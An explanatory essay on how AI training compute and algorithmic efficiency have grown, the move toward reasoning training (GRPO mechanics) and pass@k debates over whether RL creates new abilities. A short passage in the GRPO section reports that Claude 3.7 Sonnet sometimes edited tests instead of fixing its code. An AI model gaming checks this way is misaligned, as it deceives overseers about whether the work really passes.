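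The catch-up rate is the right one for anyone worried about who can build a dangerous model. The Rosetta Stone estimate is closer to what is needed for forecasting the best models. Rosetta Stone tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, but could not do so completely because developers often don't say whether they used distillation.

### Better data and post-training

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improves 10x a year, its methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Epoch AI finds this hard to explain by changes to the model itself, since both models have broadly the same architecture, and proposes that much of the gain comes from better training data. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks the developers care about. Surge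 AI, which supplies training data, reportedly had more than $1 billion in revenue.

The 2024 analysis could not separate gains from better data from algorithmic ones, because better training text and better learning methods both reduce the number of tokens needed. The distinction may not matter for measuring effective compute, but it matters for forecasts, since data aimed at particular tasks can raise benchmark scores without improving other abilities as much.

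Post-training is even harder to include. Epoch AI lists estimates of 5x to 30x for individual techniques and about 10x for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. These are one-off gains, and there is too little public data on post-training compute to convert them into a yearly rate. Anthropic once informally estimated 3x a year for post-training but didn't explain the figure. Epoch AI's author estimates total progress, with all training compute included, at 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says he might give a different answer on another day.

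### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that the multiplier doesn't depend on the amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by trying to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from individual improvements. They replaced individual improvements in small models with older versions and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

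The largest change was the move from the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Together with later improvements, it cut the compute needed at small scale by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts models (2x), better data (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6x) bring the total to 76x, which is still a factor of 290 short of 22,000x.

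Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that size, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's balance between parameters and data cuts it by another 3.7x, and all other changes cut it by 2.6x. Together, these make training about 3,360x more efficient than in 2012, a gain of 2.1x a year. The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

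The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. A mixture-of-experts transformer needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer, whatever its size. If developers train such models with more compute each year but change nothing else, the models' efficiency stays constant relative to ordinary transformers but grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM.

That has a large effect on forecasts. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1x a year. If the multiplier grows 1.63x each time compute grows 4.1x, it is proportional to compute^0.35. If raw growth then slows to 1.4x a year, the slowest rate in the first section's table, the multiplier grows by only 1.4^0.35 = 1.12x a year. Effective compute grows 1.57x a year, or about tenfold in five years. A forecaster who treats the multiplier as independent of compute will instead expect 1.4 × 1.63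 = 2.3x a year, or about 60-fold in five years. Multiplying the two growth rates works only while raw compute keeps growing as fast as it did when researchers measured the multiplier.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this dependence, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With A = 1,000 and T = 100, capability is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Raising A to a million leaves capability at 10,000, but raising T to 1,000 multiplies it by 100, because the developer then has enough compute to use the algorithms it already has.

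Real algorithms are unlikely to behave quite like that, and the evidence for scale dependence has a serious weakness. The LSTM experiments stopped below 1e17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also don't cover better data or post-training. Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

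*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises another possibility, that researchers found methods suited to large scale because their budgets were growing. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for different methods. But slower compute growth could make new methods harder to find. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. The slowdown in the example above is therefore plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

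### Effective compute as a unit

This ambiguity matters in practice. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it said the model had not reached the fourfold increase in effective compute that called for a full evaluation under the company's safety policy. Yet the model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus. Critics asked whether the threshold was too high, then disagreed about what the threshold meant.

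Suppose a developer starts with a model of N parameters and follows the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Next, the developer trains a model a third as large on 180N tokens, using 360N² FLOP. This model performs about as well as the first and takes less compute to run. Finally, the developer returns to the Chinchilla rule with 3N parameters and 60N tokens, using 1,080N² FLOP.

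Effective compute can mean the compute actually spent, multiplied by a factor for the architecture. By that definition, it rises threefold at each step and never triggers the fourfold threshold. It can also mean the compute an efficiently proportioned model would need for the same performance. By that definition, the first step counts as no increase and the second as a ninefold increase, so the last model needs a full evaluation. A safety threshold should follow performance, and only the second definition does, but it requires a reliable prediction of performance. Anthropic's critics knew of no detailed account of how the company calculated effective compute.

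Estimates also disagree about larger jumps. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 10,000 times more effective compute. The two models came out 2.4 years apart, so effective compute would have grown about 46x a year. Redwood Research's rate of 15x a year gives only about 670x over the same period.

A third calculation uses the Rosetta Stone scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The average slope of 0.168 converts this difference into an increase in compute of e^(1.05/0.168), or about 520x. The slope for the Llama 2 models gives 190x, and the slope for Llama 3.1 gives about 6,000x. None of these conversions accounts for the extra inference compute that GPT-5 uses for reasoning.

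### The same tenfold increase under three multipliers

Suppose a developer's raw compute grows tenfold over two years. The table shows the resulting effective compute if methods improve by 3x, 6x or 16x a year and the gain does not depend on scale.

| Source of the yearly rate | Gain from methods per year | Gain from methods in two years | Effective compute after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 9x | 90x |
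| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 36x | 360x |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 256x | 2,560x |

The results differ by a factor of 28, although the developer has the same chips in each case. The newer estimates also have wider uncertainty ranges. The main interval in the 2024 paper runs from 32x to 400x, and the Rosetta Stone range runs from 10x to 25,000x.

The last row means that the developer would have 2,560 times the compute then needed to match its starting model, which is a poor guide to how much better its new model will be. If the developer scales up a current transformer without finding new methods, its effective compute grows tenfold measured against today's transformer and about 22-fold measured against an LSTM.

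If these rates continued, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in 3.1, 2.3 or 1.8 years. Raw compute would take six years in every case, so raw FLOP is the safer unit for predicting when the next thousandfold increase will come.

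## Late 2024 to 2025: compute moves from larger base models to reasoning training

The largest pretraining runs of 2024 produced two models released in February 2025. xAI's Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP, 23 times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI published no figures for GPT-4.5, but outside estimates put it at about ten times as much as GPT-4, or 2e26 FLOP. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks even though it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. By then, developers had found that reasoning training could improve their models with less compute than larger pretraining runs.

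### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (informally called "Claude 3.6 Sonnet"). The press had declared the end of scaling the previous autumn, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm it.

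But GPT-4.5 used only ten times GPT-4's compute, instead of the hundredfold increase usual for a full GPT generation, so the scaling laws predicted only about half the usual reduction in loss. OpenAI didn't have enough chips for a full step. By You's estimate, even a run of 1e27 FLOP, 50 times GPT-4, would need at least 200,000 chips. If these were H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 145 days. Another of You's points is that a hundredfold increase every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold a year, whereas the largest training runs have grown only fivefold a year.

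The hardware shortage explains why GPT-5 did not use 100 times more training compute than GPT-4, but not why it used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to better returns on post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had planned to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance while spending only $20 million on pretraining.

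OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. New training methods need many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. The methods also need practice problems that someone has to write or collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

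This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. It also applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

Other models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. Two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models had still used less than three times its training compute. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, the successor to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

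### Had pretraining stalled?

Observers disagreed about whether the slowdown in pretraining growth was temporary. In November 2025, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord wrote in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this growth had stalled and that reasoning training had kept progress going. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov held that it had only paused for lack of hardware. According to a supporter's summary of his argument, GPT-4.5 was too small a step to show that returns had fallen, and the compute for another hundredfold step would arrive only between 2028 and 2030.

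Ord replied that he and Nesov disagreed less than it seemed, because people were treating three separate claims as one: that the scaling laws hold, that training compute keeps growing, and that each tenfold increase is worth its cost.

He accepts that the scaling laws may well hold, perhaps without even a kink in the curve. Neither he nor Nesov claims that loss has stopped falling as expected.

Training compute grew much faster for the largest models than for the best ones. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, in line with the trend. But according to Epoch AI estimates that Ord cites, the training compute of OpenAI's leading model only about doubled in almost three years. Ord puts growth for frontier models at less than 3x a year, down from more than 10x.

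The disagreement is about how much a tenfold increase in pretraining compute helps. Ord thinks it helps less than it used to, possibly because developers had already used all the books and had only material such as Reddit comments left to add. He estimates that the boost to AI progress from pretraining growth has roughly halved since GPT-4. He cites as evidence that OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5 and that xAI had scaled the furthest without getting the best model.

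This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because people compared GPT-4.5 with models that had newer training methods. Its reception shows that ten times more pretraining was less worthwhile in 2025 than the alternatives, but not that the increase helped less than earlier ones had. The cost of serving very large models also held companies back, and better chips reduce that cost. Nesov has the better argument about scaling itself, though Ord is right that the size of the base model no longer decided who had the best system. The larger base models of 2026 are a fairer test of scaling than GPT-4.5.

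### How reasoning training works

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text that already exists. In reasoning training, it learns from its own attempts at problems. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model R1, is a relatively simple example. Each round has four steps:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several separate solutions, called rollouts. They differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.
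2. An automatic checker compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0.
3. The training program works out how much better or worse each solution did than the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more probable, and those of solutions with a negative advantage less probable.

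If the model writes 16 solutions and 4 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly.

If all 16 solutions are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The best problems are ones the model solves some of the time, and developers have to run the model many times to find them. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 problems in one stage of training its Qwen model, but each had to be as hard as possible while still within the model's ability.

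Step 4 includes a safeguard against large changes. For each token, the program calculates the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a version of GRPO that maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ) × advantage)

where clip(ρ) keeps the ratio within a fixed range around 1. Once a token from a successful solution has become more probable by the permitted amount, raising its probability further brings no benefit. A few lucky solutions therefore can't change the model too much at once.

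The older algorithm PPO also uses a second model, called a critic, to predict rewards. GRPO saves memory by using the group average instead. Patel and AJ expect the large companies to prefer their own versions of PPO, because those companies are less short of compute.

The reward is a crude signal because it covers the whole solution, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning gets full credit. Patel and AJ suspect that this is why o3 often makes things up. Models can also exploit a weak checker. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code.

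### Why reasoning training uses chips less fully

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes another 6, so reasoning training takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token the model writes and then learns from. Generation is a quarter of this compute but takes a much larger share of the time. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips must read all its active parameters from memory for each one, so they are idle much of the time while data loads. Training on a finished solution is faster because the chips can process all its tokens in parallel. Solutions that the program discards, because every solution in the group was right or every one was wrong, add to the generation compute but not to the training compute.

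Other delays come from coordination. Some solutions are much longer than others, so chips that finish early may have to wait for the rest. After each update, the new parameters have to reach every chip that generates solutions. Coding problems also require running programs on separate machines with ordinary processors, and the model has to wait for the results.

Developers reduce the waiting by using some chips to generate solutions and others to train. In the setup that Khatri and colleagues prefer, the generating chips run continuously and receive new parameters as soon as they are ready, even partway through a solution. The training chips pause if they get eight updates ahead. Some solutions then come partly from an outdated model, but the ratio ρ corrects for much of the difference. This setup reached about the same final performance as the usual method with considerably less compute.

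Low utilisation makes the FLOP used in reasoning training harder to estimate. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the reasoning training of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model. At 30% utilisation that is 1.5e23 FLOP, but at 10% it would be 5e22. Low utilisation also means that reasoning training could take half of a company's chip time but much less than half of its FLOP.

However, Patel and AJ note that developers can spread the work of generating solutions over several data centres or do it at night, when users need fewer chips. The size of the largest data centre therefore limits reasoning training less than it limits pretraining.

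### What the first reasoning models gained

Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which OpenAI probably developed from GPT-4o. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided that by GPT-4o's actual training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the result was about 9x.

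They repeated this for two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and Mock AIME, and for other pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude results ranged from 1x to 100x, and the central estimate for early reasoning models was around 10x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

However, they also used more inference compute. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied that by 10 to 20. Epoch AI compared its scores with and without extended thinking and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Since the two gains multiply, each would be a little over 3x. The gain credited to training includes some benefit from the longer answers Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives even with extended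 thinking off.

The estimate may also be too low because newer GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. This makes additional pretraining look more effective than it was, and so understates how much would be needed to match a reasoning model. Pairing each reasoning model with its base model also involves some guesswork, since o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. A tenfold gain is reasonable as an order of magnitude for these science and mathematics tests, but scores on some other benchmarks hardly improved.

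### The one-time catch-up

The first reasoning runs were so small that developers could make them many times larger without adding much to the total cost. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* collected the few published figures.

| Model | Compute for reasoning training | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 1e20 FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 1e23 FLOP | under 1% |
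| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6e23 FLOP | about 20% |

Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on solutions written by other reasoning models, so their low compute figures may be a poor guide to what o1 needed. DeepSeek-R1 is a better comparison because its scores were close to o1's. Multiplying its roughly 2 trillion tokens of generated solutions by 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token gives an estimate of 5.9e23 FLOP for its reasoning training.

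This is probably too high. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 H800-hours for the reasoning training of R1-Zero, a sister model, which is only 3.75% of the chip-hours for pretraining. In that time, the chips could have performed at most 3.6e23 FLOP at full 16-bit speed, or 1.4e23 at 40% utilisation. R1 had additional training, but the true share was probably well below 20%.

Developers then scaled up reasoning training very quickly. An OpenAI chart shows that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute. The chart almost certainly covers only reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on it scored about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. That would hardly be possible if the figures included pretraining.

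Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. If reasoning training grows at that rate from 6e23 FLOP in January 2025, and the largest training run grows fivefold a year from 4.6e26 FLOP, reasoning training catches up in about 15 months. If it starts at 1.4e23 FLOP, it takes 18 months, so the uncertainty about R1 makes little difference. After that, reasoning training can grow only about as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about 4x a year.

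xAI apparently got there much sooner. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with roughly as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining. If the chart measures chip time, the share in FLOP would be smaller. Ord doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had reached this point by November 2025, but thought they were probably close. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI, yet Transformer reports that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Spending as much on reasoning training as on pretraining was clearly not enough to put xAI ahead.

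Once reasoning training uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it further adds far more to the total. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and shows the effect of increasing reasoning training tenfold. The first and third rows are Ord's examples, and the others use the same arithmetic.

| Reasoning training before the increase | Total cost before | Total cost after | Increase in total cost |
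|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1x |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2x |

A developer whose total compute grows fivefold a year needs about a year for the step in the third row and 1.4 years for the step in the fourth. OpenAI needed only four months for the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 because reasoning training was still a small part of the total. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the fast growth to last little more than another year.

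Compute may not be the only limit on reasoning training. Developers also need enough varied and suitably hard problems, and experiments may cost far more than the final run. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, described pretraining as on hold until reasoning training catches up. Once the two cost about the same, spending an extra dollar on reasoning training no longer has such an obvious advantage over spending it on pretraining.

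### What 10,000 times more reasoning training buys

Future growth will therefore be expensive, so the return on each tenfold increase matters more. Ord estimated this return from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, one plotting AIME scores against reasoning-training compute and the other against inference compute. Both trends are roughly straight lines when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reasoning-training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

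The line for training is about half as steep, so training needs twice as many factors of ten for the same improvement. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reasoning training. The later chart for o3 fits this rule, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. A comparison of the two models also fits, since o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times more reasoning training.

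That can still be a good deal, because a company pays for training once but for additional inference every time someone uses the model. If ten times more reasoning training raises the total training cost by only 10% and cuts token use by two thirds, a company with many users should do it. Ord is concerned about what happens after the catch-up, when the same tenfold increase costs 5 to 10 times more.

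He also compares reasoning training with pretraining. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference. By his rule, 1,000 times more inference is worth 1,000,000 times more reasoning training, so an improvement as large as one GPT generation would require that millionfold increase. For Grok 4, this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity.

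In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected a further tenfold increase to bring one more jump in reasoning ability, after which scaling would no longer be cheap. A month later he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

The 10,000x figure is reasonably well supported for OpenAI's models on AIME. The 1,000,000x figure is much less well supported because it also depends on a conversion between training and inference compute that researchers measured on quite different systems.

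Ord attributed the poor returns to reasoning training providing less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, because a long solution earns only a single reward. One reply objected that if reasoning training were always 10,000 times less efficient, the whole line on the chart would move sideways without changing its slope. The slope would be shallower only if efficiency got worse as training went on.

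Ord accepted this and suggested why it might get worse. In DeepSeek's training, the average solution grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would make the line half as steep. That explains only part of the gap between a million and a hundred.

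The same critic argued that returns to reasoning training should improve. He said compute had grown faster than the supply of good problems, so models were being trained too much on too few of them, and that developers would spend more on problems as compute became expensive. He guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more reasoning training. Even at the lower figure, scaling up reasoning training would improve general ability much less than scaling up pretraining by the same factor, although reasoning training can teach skills that ordinary text does not.

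### Where the curves flatten

A straight line can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues studied how it bends, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers measured its success rate on 1,000 other problems from the same collection. They fitted this curve:

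success rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steep the curve is, and was about 2 for the best recipe in one set of comparisons. At that value, the model has made 20% of its total gain at half of Cmid, 80% at twice Cmid and 99% at ten times Cmid.

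The curve predicted later results well. In the longest run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the results from the next 50,000. It also showed which changes to the method raise the ceiling and which only help the model approach it faster. In one comparison, calculating the model's final token probabilities more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while several popular techniques mainly affected speed. Some methods that looked better early in training ended up worse.

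By this curve, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes only four times as much compute, whereas Ord's figure for raising a score from 20% to 80% is 10,000 times. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Khatri and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on the same problems, while OpenAI could change both the model and the problems between o1 and o3. The flattening is therefore a limit for a particular model, method and set of problems.

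Developers can raise that limit, but this usually takes more compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the performance limit. A larger mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much compute for reasoning training, though its pretraining had used more.

Plateaus are hard to predict because a curve can fit early training results well without showing how much improvement is left. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen model for 200 steps, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. A straight line on a logarithmic scale and an S-shaped curve both fitted the results almost perfectly. They then trained for another 150 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics version stayed closer to the straight line, while the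 mixed version flattened as the S-shaped curve had predicted.

Evidence from the largest companies is scarce. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows success on training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and accuracy also improving on unseen problems. This is encouraging, but the charts are Meta's own, and they measure training in steps, which use different amounts of compute depending on the length of the solutions.

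Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how pretraining and reasoning training affect each other. They used chess because doing this with large language models would be far too expensive. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then gave them reasoning training on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

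Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reasoning training and gained more from each further tenfold increase in that training. The researchers saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model they had trained on mathematical text. The best share of compute to use for reasoning training rose with the total compute budget. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32%.

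Their largest chess pretraining runs used 6.5e19 FLOP, about seven million times less than Grok 3, so these percentages can't be used to predict results for frontier models. But if the pattern holds at frontier scale, a larger base model makes later reasoning training more productive. Tests of GPT-4.5 without reasoning training would then have understated the benefit of its additional pretraining.

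## Does reasoning training carry over to other tasks?

Reasoning training clearly makes models better at the kinds of mathematics and coding problems they practise on. Its wider value depends on three questions that people often treat as one. Does practice on mathematics and code help in other fields? Does it create abilities the base model lacked, or only make existing ones more reliable? Does a larger base model make new abilities or gains in other fields more likely? The answers can differ, since a model could learn entirely new mathematics without getting any better at law, while training that adds no new abilities could still help in every field, for example by getting a model to check its work every time instead of occasionally.

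### New abilities or more reliable ones

The best-known study of whether reasoning training creates abilities comes mainly from Tsinghua University. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training by their pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

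pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reasoning training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. The table shows the average over both problems.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 50% |

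With one attempt, the trained model does five times as well as the base model. With 14 or more attempts, the base model does better because it still occasionally solves the second problem.

Researchers don't know p, so they collect n solutions, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. If 3 of 256 solutions are correct, the estimates are 1.2% for pass@1 and 18% for pass@16.

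Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in almost all their comparisons. In one experiment, they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
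| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Base models usually overtook their trained versions after tens to hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, another mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on coding and visual problems. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

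The researchers concluded that current reasoning training mostly elicits abilities, meaning that it makes a model reliably show what it could already do. They argue that the base model determines which solutions come up during training, and that training can only reinforce those. Models that learned from the solutions of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed above their base model at every k the researchers tested, so imitating a stronger model did add something new.

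These experiments were small by industry standards, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. To show that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, they measured the probability it assigned to those solutions, but for only two problems. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

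### Lucky guesses

A model can also reach the right answer by luck, which makes pass@k less meaningful at high k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64% chance of including the right answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this objection, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32. In that range, trained models usually look better than their base models.

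Guessing probably doesn't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly. The crossover also appears in coding, where a lucky guess is almost impossible because a program has to pass a series of tests.

Other researchers proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if a second model also approves the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested it by inserting errors into the reasoning and the final answers separately. When most answers are right, CoT-Pass@k nearly matches ordinary pass@k. The average difference between the two fell from 19.7 points for one generation of models to 4.1 for the next, so CoT-Pass@k is of little use for checking strong models.

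### Longer training and results from 2026

The main counterexample to the elicitation view is ProRL, a much longer training run that Nvidia researchers published in 2025, claiming that it expands the range of problems a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with its base model on tasks such as graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. On a hard version, the ProRL model solved 96% of problems at the first attempt and all of them within two. The base model solved 12% at the first attempt, 46% within eight, 98% within 1,024 and all of them within 2,048.

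ProRL turned a model that usually fails at this task into one that almost always succeeds. That improvement is what matters to a user, even though it isn't a new ability by the Tsinghua standard.

More training steps alone did not extend these gains indefinitely. *BroRL* (2025) continued training from the point where ProRL had levelled off, at about 3,000 steps. With 16 attempts per problem, as in ProRL, the average mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.1, then slipped to 62.0. Using 32 times as many attempts, 512 per problem, raised the coding score by a modest 1.5 points, twice the gain with 16 attempts.

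*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests that pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. It tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a growing number of others. Updating the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. (GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so presumably some later attempts succeeded.) Training on easier problems could lower pass@256. The Tsinghua results fit this account, since pass@1 rose 16 points on the practice problems between steps 150 and 450 but only 3 on new ones.

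The loss is also partly avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a method that protects the model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only rarely, and most of the method's advantage comes from keeping that ability. The method only preserves what the base model could already do. To go further, the paper recommends tools such as distillation, search or a curriculum. *INFUSER* (2026) reports a different training method that kept an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ahead of its base model on four mathematics tests at every number of attempts up to 128. On BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the base model overtook it at only four attempts.

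*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the most convincing account of how elicitation can produce an ability that looks new. If a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem about twice in 100,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail 256 times in a row. If the reliability of each step rises to 95%, the model succeeds in 21% of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

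*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the elicitation view. In arithmetic, reasoning training changed the model's answers but left its internal representations of reasoning errors much the same. Arithmetic is a narrow test, and the result may not hold for longer problems.

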